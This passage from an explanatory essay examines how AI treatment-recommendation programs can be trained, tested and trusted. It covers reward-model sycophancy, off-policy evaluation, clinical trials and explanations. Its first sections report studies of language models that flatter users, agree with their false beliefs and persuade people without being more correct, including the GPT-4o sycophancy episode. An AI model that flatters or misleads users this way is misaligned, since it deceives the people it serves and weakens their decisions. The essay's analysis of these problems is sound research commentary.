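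Training on ratings can favour the approved option in two ways. If nearly all raters like radiotherapy, the reward model learns to score it highly, whoever is asking. If the raters disagree, the reward model can predict their choices better by using hints in the question, such as "I'm inclined to irradiate", and rewarding whichever answer matches, a pattern called sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues point out that sycophancy can develop even when the ratings cover both sides of an issue. A researcher can detect it by changing the user's stated opinion and asking again, but this test would not reveal a bias that all the raters shared, because the answer would stay the same.

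### What ratings have taught language models

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Those models are long obsolete, but the researchers' investigation of the cause has remained more relevant.

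They took 15,000 comparisons from a public set of human ratings, had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, and no single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a bonus of about 0.24 in the formula above, less than a third of the 0.8 in the example. A bonus that small changes the winner only when raters see little difference in quality. But raters may see little difference between two treatments with very different survival rates, so the bonus could still decide which one wins.

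Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared the rewards for different replies. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked the most convincing agreeing replies from thousands of drafts. Still, corrections did much worse without reasons, which suggests that a recommendation without reasons is especially likely to score poorly when it contradicts the user.

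Best-of-N sampling with this reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy, but during reinforcement learning with the same reward model, some forms increased, including praise for work the user said they liked. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so imitation and the initial training on text probably also contributed.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human ratings (RLHF) made wrong answers harder to catch. They recruited 35 people to judge answers about long stories within three minutes, and ten students to judge computer programs within ten minutes. The training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

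Researchers cited this widely, but the evidence has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic. In the story task, for example, the code cut the stories so short that the model usually lacked the passage it needed. Without that passage, the model could raise its score only by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim, though they did not repeat the tests with human judges. The 24 and 18 points are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does.

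More recently, Shapira and colleagues measured the reward itself. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

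Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta studied an earlier stage, the ratings, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. When they checked its grades against people's, the two matched about 92% of the time. The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

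| Set of ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is deserved. But the third column shows that it depends heavily on the source of the ratings. People voting on Chatbot Arena, who had asked the questions themselves, strongly preferred answers that backed them on moral and personal matters where they were wrong. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that ratings would be more biased when the person who asks also does the rating, though the three sets differ in many other ways.

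The same study found a larger effect after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Conversations from a different user also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. A hospital that connects its program to the doctor's past notes may therefore make the program somewhat more sycophantic while giving it useful context.

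### What users reward

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined whether people like it when a model agrees with them. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 47% more than people who had answered the same requests. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. When told to output only a verdict, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster, the gap between models and people looks larger than it would in a random sample.

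Two experiments with 1,604 people followed. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read an AI response that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable or as unreasonable. The agreeing version changed people's answers by these amounts, relative to the disagreeing one:

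| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability and reliability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

Participants called the agreeing and disagreeing models objective or fair about equally often, so they had not noticed that the agreeing one was built to take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version under the same title in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They found a similar figure for the models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

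The comparison is between a model that approves and one that condemns, so it doesn't show how people would rate an adviser who weighed both sides, and who might do better than either. For training, though, which model people rate higher matters more than by how much. A developer who used these quality ratings as a reward would be rewarding agreement in cases where agreement left people less willing to put things right.

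On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update included several changes, one of which was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI later wrote that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons.

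OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it because users had responded well. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

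If approval is used both to train a system and to test it, a system that has learned to win approval will pass. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because flattery is visible in a long conversation. If a program prints only "Radiotherapy" to doctors who favour radiotherapy, they can't tell from that answer whether it was chosen to please them.

### When nobody can measure the outcome

The evidence suggests that people usually approve of an option because it is good. Sharma and colleagues found that raters reward truthfulness, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user is right. Ratings therefore work well where raters can recognise a good answer. For the man with the tumour, ratings would record which treatment doctors favour, but the doctors may not know which one would keep him alive longest. Bhattacharjee and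 colleagues add that even ratings that reward agreement for the right reasons can teach a model to favour agreement in general.

Developers also say that they are reducing sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to the model's training and standing instructions, and in a longer account the company committed to testing for sycophancy before each release. The longer account gave no figure for any reduction. A figure would be useful, but it would usually come from questions with known answers, or from checking whether a model's answer changes with the user's stated opinion. The second kind of test works even when nobody knows the best option, so a developer could run it on the doctor's program. But the program could pass and still recommend radiotherapy to everyone because its raters all liked it.

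Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked example it is 0.3, which makes the two rewards equal and leaves radiotherapy at its original 40%. Subtracting the full 0.8 that agreement adds to the reward would bring radiotherapy down to 5% at β = 5. For either penalty, the developer has to know that the user's belief is false, which here means knowing that monitoring is better. She could instead subtract 0.8 from every agreeing answer, right or wrong, but to estimate that amount she needs some cases where she can separate an answer's quality from its agreement with the user. If her estimate is too high, she trains the program to contradict doctors who are right.

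Some developers replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against written criteria. Shapira and colleagues see their findings as support for this, since written criteria need not inherit the raters' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that written criteria can also encourage sycophancy. They searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a grading model favour sycophantic answers, and trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that either emphasised or suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. The effect is small, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so carefully written criteria may avoid the problem. But the grading model also has to judge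 which treatment is better, and it does so, like a human rater, without information about how long the patient will live.

Training on measured outcomes removes this bias. If a proof checker rejects a proof, the user's belief in the theorem makes no difference, and Shapira and colleagues treat any remaining preference for agreement in such a reward as a fault in how the check was specified. But the developer can reward only what she can measure in time for training. Ten-year survival takes ten years to measure, so suppose she instead rewards a fall in the tumour marker in the man's blood after one year. Radiotherapy usually lowers the marker, while monitoring leaves the tumour untreated, so the program would learn to recommend radiotherapy to almost everyone, including men who would have lived just as long without it.

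## Checking the system by its record of outcomes

A doctor has good reason to prescribe a drug, even without knowing how it works, if patients randomly chosen to receive it in a large trial lived longer than the rest. In the same way, if men whose doctors followed the program lived longer than similar men whose doctors did not, she would have a reason to follow it even when it printed only "Radiotherapy". Survival doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the advice, so this evidence avoids the bias that comes from training and testing on approval.

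Algorithmic predictions have done well when researchers checked them against actual results. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 136 studies that compared algorithms with clinicians on health-related predictions. The algorithms did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in eight, and the two did about equally well in the other 64.

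A prediction is easier to check than a recommendation. If a program predicts that a man will be alive in a year, the hospital can wait a year and see. To check a recommendation of radiotherapy over monitoring, the hospital would need to know how he would have done under each, and he gets only one of them.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Data have *selective labels* when earlier decisions determined which outcomes were observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this with bail. If a judge detains a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether he would have turned up in court or committed another crime. A program that learns from the defendants whom judges released may therefore be wrong about the ones they detained. The usual statistical corrections assume that every case had a real chance of having its outcome observed. *Learning under selective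 labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is unreasonable when experts all decide the same way about some kinds of case.

In medicine every patient has an outcome, but only for the treatment he received. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists this problem separately from selective labels, but the two leave similar gaps in the doctor's records. If she overrides the program and operates, and the man dies, she can't tell whether radiotherapy would have saved him. If she follows the program and he lives, she still won't know whether monitoring would have worked just as well.

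The program's overall success rate is little help in judging whether it is better than the doctor. A program that copied all her decisions would have the same success rate as her, which would look impressive if she is good. To find out whether the program is better, researchers have to look at the cases where it would have decided differently.

### Testing a program on old decisions

Researchers call a rule for choosing treatments a *policy*. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how well a new policy would do from records of decisions made under an old one. The standard method is *importance sampling*. For N patients with one treatment decision each, the estimated value of the new policy is

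V = (1/N) × Σ R_i × π_new(a_i | x_i) / π_old(a_i | x_i).

Here x_i is the recorded information about patient i, a_i is the treatment his doctor gave him, and R_i is his outcome, say 1 if he survived and 0 if he died. The two π terms are the probabilities that the new policy and the doctors would give that treatment to a patient with the same record. A program that prints a single option assigns that option a probability of 1 and every other option 0. Patients who received any other treatment get a weight of zero and drop out of the sum.

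Suppose a hospital has the records of 1,000 men, of whom 800 had radiotherapy and 200 had monitoring. A new program would recommend monitoring to all of them. Doctors chose monitoring 20% of the time, so each monitored man counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5 men. If 183 of the 200 were alive after ten years, the estimated ten-year survival rate under the program is 183 × 5 / 1,000 = 91.5%.

That figure is right only if three assumptions hold:

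- For every kind of patient, doctors sometimes chose the option that the new program recommends.
- The file records everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.
- The researchers know how likely the doctors were to choose each option. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that human clinicians don't supply these probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them.

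The second assumption is the hardest to defend. Suppose the doctors could see from scans which tumours were aggressive, but nobody entered this in the database:

| Tumour | Men | Monitored | Alive after ten years of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 180 | 171 (95%) |
| Aggressive | 500 | 20 | 12 (60%) |

The doctors mostly reserved monitoring for men with slow-growing tumours. If the program put everyone on monitoring, the half with slow-growing tumours would have a 95% chance of survival and the other half 60%, for an average of 77.5%. The estimate of 91.5% was 14 points too high. If the file had included the scan results, the weights would have been 500/180 for the first group and 500/20 for the second, and the formula would have given 77.5%.

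No statistical test on the file alone can show that such a factor is missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers, such as judges, who see information that isn't in the data. For that case it derives only a range of possible values, and only for some ways of scoring errors. A single figure requires the assumption that the recorded data explain which outcomes are missing.

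Even a complete file may contain too few cases. Suppose the program departs from usual practice in 2,000 cases and doctors happened to take its option in 5% of them, leaving 100 usable cases. If 80 of those patients survived, the standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically lies from the true rate, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. If the program's option raises survival from 77% to 80%, 100 cases are too few to distinguish that gain from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 1,400 usable cases, which means about 28,000 departures from usual practice.

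If the program agreed with the doctors in another 18,000 cases, researchers would know the survival rate in those cases with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But those patients would have had the same treatment without the program. The record has the least data on cases where the program disagrees with its users, and those are the only cases where following it could change the treatment.

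### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from hospital records shows how these problems combine. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system for treating sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Every four hours, the system recommends one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers trained it to maximize survival using records from one American hospital, then tested it on records from 128 hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of its policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' own decisions at 56.9. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses it recommended.

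A few months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including Komorowski, had shown how both kinds of evidence can mislead in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained a similar system on data from sepsis patients, holding back 3,855 patients for testing. Sepsis treatment involves a series of decisions, so the ratio in the formula becomes a product of ratios, one for each four-hour interval. A single departure from the recommended dose reduces a patient's weight to zero. The average stay was 13 intervals. If doctors gave the recommended dose 60% of the time, only about one patient in 770 would receive it in all 13.

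On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted towards the estimate. They were also unusual, with an average stay of 3.7 intervals. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice would have left only 167 patients in the estimate.

One version of the estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all others, including the doctors' own. Its estimate for that policy counted only patients who had received neither, and they had been less ill to begin with.

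Gottesman and colleagues also plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and the actual dose. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, as it later was for the AI Clinician. But they got the same U-shaped curve for a policy that recommended random doses and for one that recommended no treatment, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to match the doses survivors received.

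In 2019 Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician on similar grounds, because they found that a zero-drug policy usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the estimator scores a zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They said the AI Clinician did not benefit from this bias, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. It also avoided rare treatments. In 513 of its 750 patient states, doctors had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. The researchers accepted that "little inference can be drawn" where the system and the doctors differ, and they called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

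The reply does show that the AI Clinician isn't effectively a zero-drug policy. But it doesn't rule out subtler selection bias, because patients who happened to get the recommended doses may have been easier to treat in ways that the dataset didn't record. If an estimator can rank withholding treatment above giving it, its estimates are weak evidence that any policy saves lives.

Gottesman and colleagues still thought it would be wrong to ignore hospital records, comparing that to telling a clinician not to learn from colleagues. They advised researchers to evaluate only treatments that doctors already give and policies close to current practice, although a program that stays close to current practice has less room to improve on it. They also suggested letting a system recommend several options for the same patient, because far more old cases then match one of them. A single option is therefore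 harder to check against old records than several.

### What trials have found

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a later study that covered more hospitals but fewer patients, with records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The researchers trained a system to decide when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already on norepinephrine. According to UMEM's *Time to Add Vaso?*, an emergency-medicine teaching note, the system recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment was consistent with the system's rule.

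This example has far more usable cases than the sepsis example above, but nobody assigned the treatments at random. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which reports a similar analysis of herbal prescriptions, warns that patients whose care matches a system's advice may simply be better managed overall. The same could be true of vasopressin, if the hospitals that start it early are also better in other ways.

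Observing a program in live use doesn't remove this problem. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of the sepsis alarm TREWS across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. But the clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and they may have been slower with patients whose condition was harder to recognise or treat.

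A randomised trial solves this problem by taking the choice away from doctors. Whenever the doctor and the program disagree, a coin toss determines whose option the patient gets. Aggressive tumours would then be about equally common in both groups, whether or not anyone recorded them. The 2,000 disagreements would give 1,000 patients in each group and a standard error of 1.8 points for the difference in survival, much smaller than the earlier 4 points. The trial would still miss a 3-point gain more often than not. An 80% chance of finding it would require about 5,600 disagreements, compared with 28,000 when doctors choose and only 5% take the program's option.

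Researchers more often randomise access to the program. This shows how it performs with real users, who may ignore it, but the results also include cases where the program changes nothing. If it disagrees with doctors in 10% of cases and they follow its advice in half of those, a 3-point gain among the patients whose treatment changes shrinks to 0.15 points across all patients. Detecting that would take more than a million patients in each group. Such a trial is practical only if the program changes many decisions or improves outcomes by a lot.

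One recent trial did find a benefit. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) reports on PETRUSHKA, a program that helps doctors and patients choose an antidepressant. The trial included more than 500 adults with depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK. Those who used the program were around 40% less likely than those given usual care to stop taking their drug within eight weeks, and their symptoms of depression and anxiety had improved more after 24 weeks.

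This is much stronger evidence than any of the sepsis studies provide, but it applies to the program together with the way people used it. Patients using PETRUSHKA say which side effects they most want to avoid, and they go through the program with their doctor. Some of the benefit may come from that conversation, so the trial doesn't show that patients would have done as well if the program had printed only the name of a drug.

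Another trial shows why a comparison group matters. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* tested an algorithm that learned which supportive text messages to send and when. One group got messages chosen by the algorithm, a second got messages chosen at random, and a third got only a request to report their mood. Depression scores fell by 25% on average across the groups, and the algorithm's group did no better overall than the others. Without the other two groups, the developers could have credited the algorithm with the whole improvement. Participants with mild depression seemed to benefit more from the algorithm, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

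### How people respond to a record

People do pay attention to outcomes. Ahn and colleagues compared the effect of seeing outcomes with that of seeing explanations, in two experiments with 1,511 participants. As before, participants predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. They gave a probability for each couple, then saw the prediction of a model that was about 79% accurate and could revise their own. Some also saw bar charts of the factors that most influenced the model's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned the actual outcome after each couple.

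The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (initial prediction − final prediction) / (initial prediction − model's prediction).

Someone who starts at 30%, sees the model's estimate of 70% and moves to 50% has given that estimate a weight of 0.5. Seeing outcomes raised this weight by nearly a third of a standard deviation in both experiments. The effects of the bar charts were smaller and not reliable.

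Seeing outcomes improved accuracy less than it improved trust. In the first experiment, it reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations. In the second, it reduced them by about 0.05, which could easily be chance. The charts had no measurable effect on errors in either experiment. So seeing outcomes helped more than seeing explanations, but only the effect on trust held up in both experiments.

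Part of the reason is that people overreacted to feedback. With feedback, they moved their guesses past the model's prediction 21% of the time, compared with 8% without it. They also moved away from the prediction more often, in 7% of cases instead of 3%. If they had followed the model on one couple and its prediction turned out worse than their own guess, they tended to go against the model afterwards.

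Only ten couples counted in the experiment, which is too few to judge a model by. A model that is right 60% of the time would still get at least eight of ten right about one time in six. Telling people a model's accuracy over a much larger set, as Lu and Yin did, gives them a better basis for judging it. The participants also had an advantage over the doctor, because they learned what each couple decided regardless of their own predictions. The doctor sees the result of only the treatment each patient receives, and for prostate cancer she may wait ten years for it.

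### Equally accurate programs that disagree

A good overall record doesn't establish that a particular recommendation is right. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used the same method to build two models that scored applicants to a selective American university, training one on a single year of applications and the other on two. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from the following year's early round, the first model ranked the admitted one higher 81% of the time and the second 82%. Yet when the researchers sorted 19,545 applicants into ten bands by score, the two models disagreed on which band 73% of them belonged in.

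Treatment programs can be even less stable. Gottesman and colleagues trained their sepsis system five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the step that groups patients. On average, the later versions recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. A doctor who sees one recommendation without reasons can't know that another run would have produced a different one.

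Lee and colleagues tested whether this arbitrariness affects people by randomly choosing which model's score the admissions officers saw. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That is reassuring, since the officers evidently relied on much besides the score. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the data are compatible with an effect of up to about one percentage point, or a quarter of that rate.

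The models' accuracy also measures only how well they predict whether the university would admit an applicant, which is what Lee and colleagues trained them to do. It doesn't measure how well the applicant would do there. A high score therefore marks the approved option, much as a green label did in Watson for Oncology.

### Stated confidence

A program could warn the doctor about uncertain recommendations by printing a probability with each one. This helps only if the program is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of patients given a 90% chance of survival do survive. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, also want models to communicate their uncertainty clearly and avoid overconfident outputs.

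Calibration is a property of groups, and two well-calibrated programs can give the same man different advice. Suppose that ten-year survival after radiotherapy depends on age and a blood marker as follows, with equal numbers of men in each cell:

| | Low marker | High marker |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 95% | 85% |
| 70 or over | 85% | 75% |

One program uses only age, and gives men under 70 a 90% chance with radiotherapy and older men 80%. Another uses only the marker, and gives men with a low marker 90% and the rest 80%. Both programs' figures are correct on average for each group. The 68-year-old with a high marker gets 90% from the first program and 80% from the second, while his true figure is 85%. If monitoring offers every man 86%, the first program prints "Radiotherapy" and the second prints "Monitoring". Monitoring is better for him by one point, but neither program's calibration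 record would show which recommendation is right.

Whether the hospital can check a probability also depends on what the probability refers to. It can check a forecast of survival after radiotherapy against the men who had radiotherapy, subject to the selection problems above. But if the program prints "90% confident that radiotherapy is the best option", no patient's outcome can confirm or refute it, because nobody sees how he would have done on the other treatments. A trial can test whether men do better on average when the program reports that much confidence, but it can't show how often the program is right.

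Users may also give a model's confidence too little weight. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's stated and observed accuracy influenced trust more than its confidence did. Overall accuracy is the same figure for every patient, so the doctor can't use it to decide which recommendations to double-check.

### When conditions change

The comparison with drugs is weakest after the trial ends. A drug's chemical composition stays the same, but developers may retrain a program every few months, and the new version may recommend different treatments. Patients and treatments change too. By the time a hospital has ten-year survival figures for a prostate program, surgeons may be using better techniques, and a recommendation that was right for the patients in those figures may be wrong for the next patient.

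A program can also spread widely before anyone outside the company that made it has checked it. Many hospitals had already installed the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm for sepsis, when independent researchers tested it. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, it detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. A hospital can check an alarm this way on its own patients, since it can usually establish who had sepsis. To check treatment advice, it would also need a comparison group.

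Using a program can also distort the records people later use to check it. If a model predicts that a patient will die and the doctors stop aggressive treatment, his death will count as a correct prediction. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues list such self-fulfilling prophecies among the problems with sepsis data, although they add that in some of these cases clinicians may have correctly recognised that the patient was dying. Records from before the program was introduced are free of its influence, but they become less relevant as care changes. A hospital could instead keep randomising treatment in a small share of the cases where the doctor and the program disagree and both treatments are reasonable, so that it always has a recent and fair comparison.

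### Following a program that has proved itself

Suppose a randomised trial in men like the doctor's patient has shown that ten-year survival is 3 percentage points higher when patients get the program's option in cases where it differs from the doctor's, and her hospital still uses the version that was tested. The program recommends radiotherapy, but the doctor would have chosen monitoring. She should normally follow the program, even without seeing its reasons. If she overrides it in 100 such cases because she wants an explanation, about three more men will die within ten years.

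She still has grounds for making exceptions. Her patient may have an inflammatory bowel disease that makes radiation riskier, and if the program doesn't take bowel disease as an input, its recommendation can't have allowed for it. The FDA advises developers to list the inputs, and she can check that list without understanding the algorithm. The trial may also have included few men like him. But she would need to base exceptions on specific facts that the program lacked, because a general feeling that monitoring is better is the judgement that did worse on average in the trial.

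The trial also compared the program only with the doctors who took part. A gain of 3 points over their choices doesn't rule out a third treatment that is 5 points better than either and that neither the doctors nor the program considered. The trial measured only survival, so the man's own view of the side effects still matters.

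## Why explaining how the system reached its answer often fails to help

Few programs have a trial like that to support them. When a doctor asks why she should accept "Radiotherapy", a developer is more likely to offer her a process explanation, an account of how the program reached that answer. This can expose a mistake, but it describes the program's calculation, and she wants to know whether radiotherapy is the best treatment for this man. In many experiments, people who saw process explanations had a higher opinion of the advice or followed it more often, without getting much better at telling good advice from bad.

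### Three kinds of process explanation

Most experiments have used *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output one way or the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to calculate these numbers. Researchers can delete or mask an input and see how much the output changes. They can also fit a simple model that imitates the system on cases similar to the one being explained, or average an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. The user usually sees the numbers as a bar chart or highlighted words.

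Highlighting the most important words can hide how the program used them together. In Sun's example, a program checks a claim against a piece of evidence. The most important words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but separate scores for each word don't show that the program matched "Rodney" in the claim to "Rodney" in the evidence.

A program can also show *similar past cases*, the patients in its training data who most resemble this one, with its prediction for each and often the actual outcome. A *written rationale* gives the reasons in sentences, such as "Radiotherapy, because his blood marker is high". A language model can write one after its answer, or reason step by step before answering, which researchers call *chain of thought*.

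Sun judges explanations on three qualities. A faithful explanation describes what the system actually computed, a plausible one makes sense to the reader, and a useful one helps the reader do something, such as make a better decision. Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision.

### An exact account of a wrong score

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may be no help with the decision. Suppose the doctor's program compares only radiotherapy and monitoring, and uses three inputs. It takes the difference between this man and the average patient on each input, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results:

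score = −0.1 × age + 0.5 × marker + 0.8 × grade.

The program prints "Radiotherapy" if the score is above zero and "Monitoring" if it is below. Suppose also that a different weight for the blood marker, 0.2, would best predict which men live longer with radiotherapy. The table shows both scores for the 68-year-old.

| Input | Compared with the average patient | Program's weight | Contribution | Best weight | Contribution |
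|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 years older | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Blood marker | 4 units higher | 0.5 | +2.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Tumour grade | 1 grade lower | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Score | | | +0.9 | | −0.3 |

The program's three contributions add up to its score of 0.9, so the attribution leaves nothing out. But with the best weights the score is −0.3, and the man should have monitoring. A program that used those weights would produce an equally exact attribution. Neither chart shows whether a unit of the marker should count for 0.5 or 0.2. To find out, someone would have to compare the weights with the outcomes of many patients, which brings back all the difficulties with hospital records.

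The program might have learned the 0.5 by imitating doctors who treat high markers too aggressively. If this doctor has the same habit, she will find it sensible that the marker is at the top of the chart. The chart accurately describes the calculation, but she will take its agreement with her own view as confirmation, when both reflect the same mistake.

The chart would help her if it showed something absurd, such as a large contribution from the man's postcode. A developer could do more with it, because he can collect charts for thousands of patients, notice that the marker dominates, and check that weight against survival data.

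### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the recommendation. Its standard is *complementary performance*, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

Take again the doctor who is right in 80% of cases and whose errors are independent of the program's. How often she ends up with the best treatment depends on what she does when they disagree:

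| What she does in disagreements | Program right in 90% of cases | Program right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her own choice | 80% | 80% |
| Gives way half the time, at random | 85% | 70% |
| Always gives way | 90% | 60% |
| Gives way only when the program is right | 98% | 92% |

An explanation that makes the program more convincing whatever it recommends moves her from the first row towards the third. That helps if the program is better than she is and hurts if it is worse. Either way, she and the program together never do better than the better of the two alone. To reach the last row, she has to recognise which recommendations are right.

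Fok and Weld illustrate the difference with two programs that explain their answers by highlighting text. One answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence with his birthplace in a trusted source. Anyone who reads that sentence can confirm the answer. The other program classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. But the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, and a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss that.

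To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments, as follows:

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Did person and AI together beat both alone? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but they also did so without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

Feature attribution accounts for 17 of the 21 failures, in tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a hotel review is fake. Four of the five successes come from question answering with written rationales, and the fifth comes from an experiment with mazes. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were already public. The successes also all come from tasks with a definite right answer, so part of the difference may be due to the tasks rather than the explanations.

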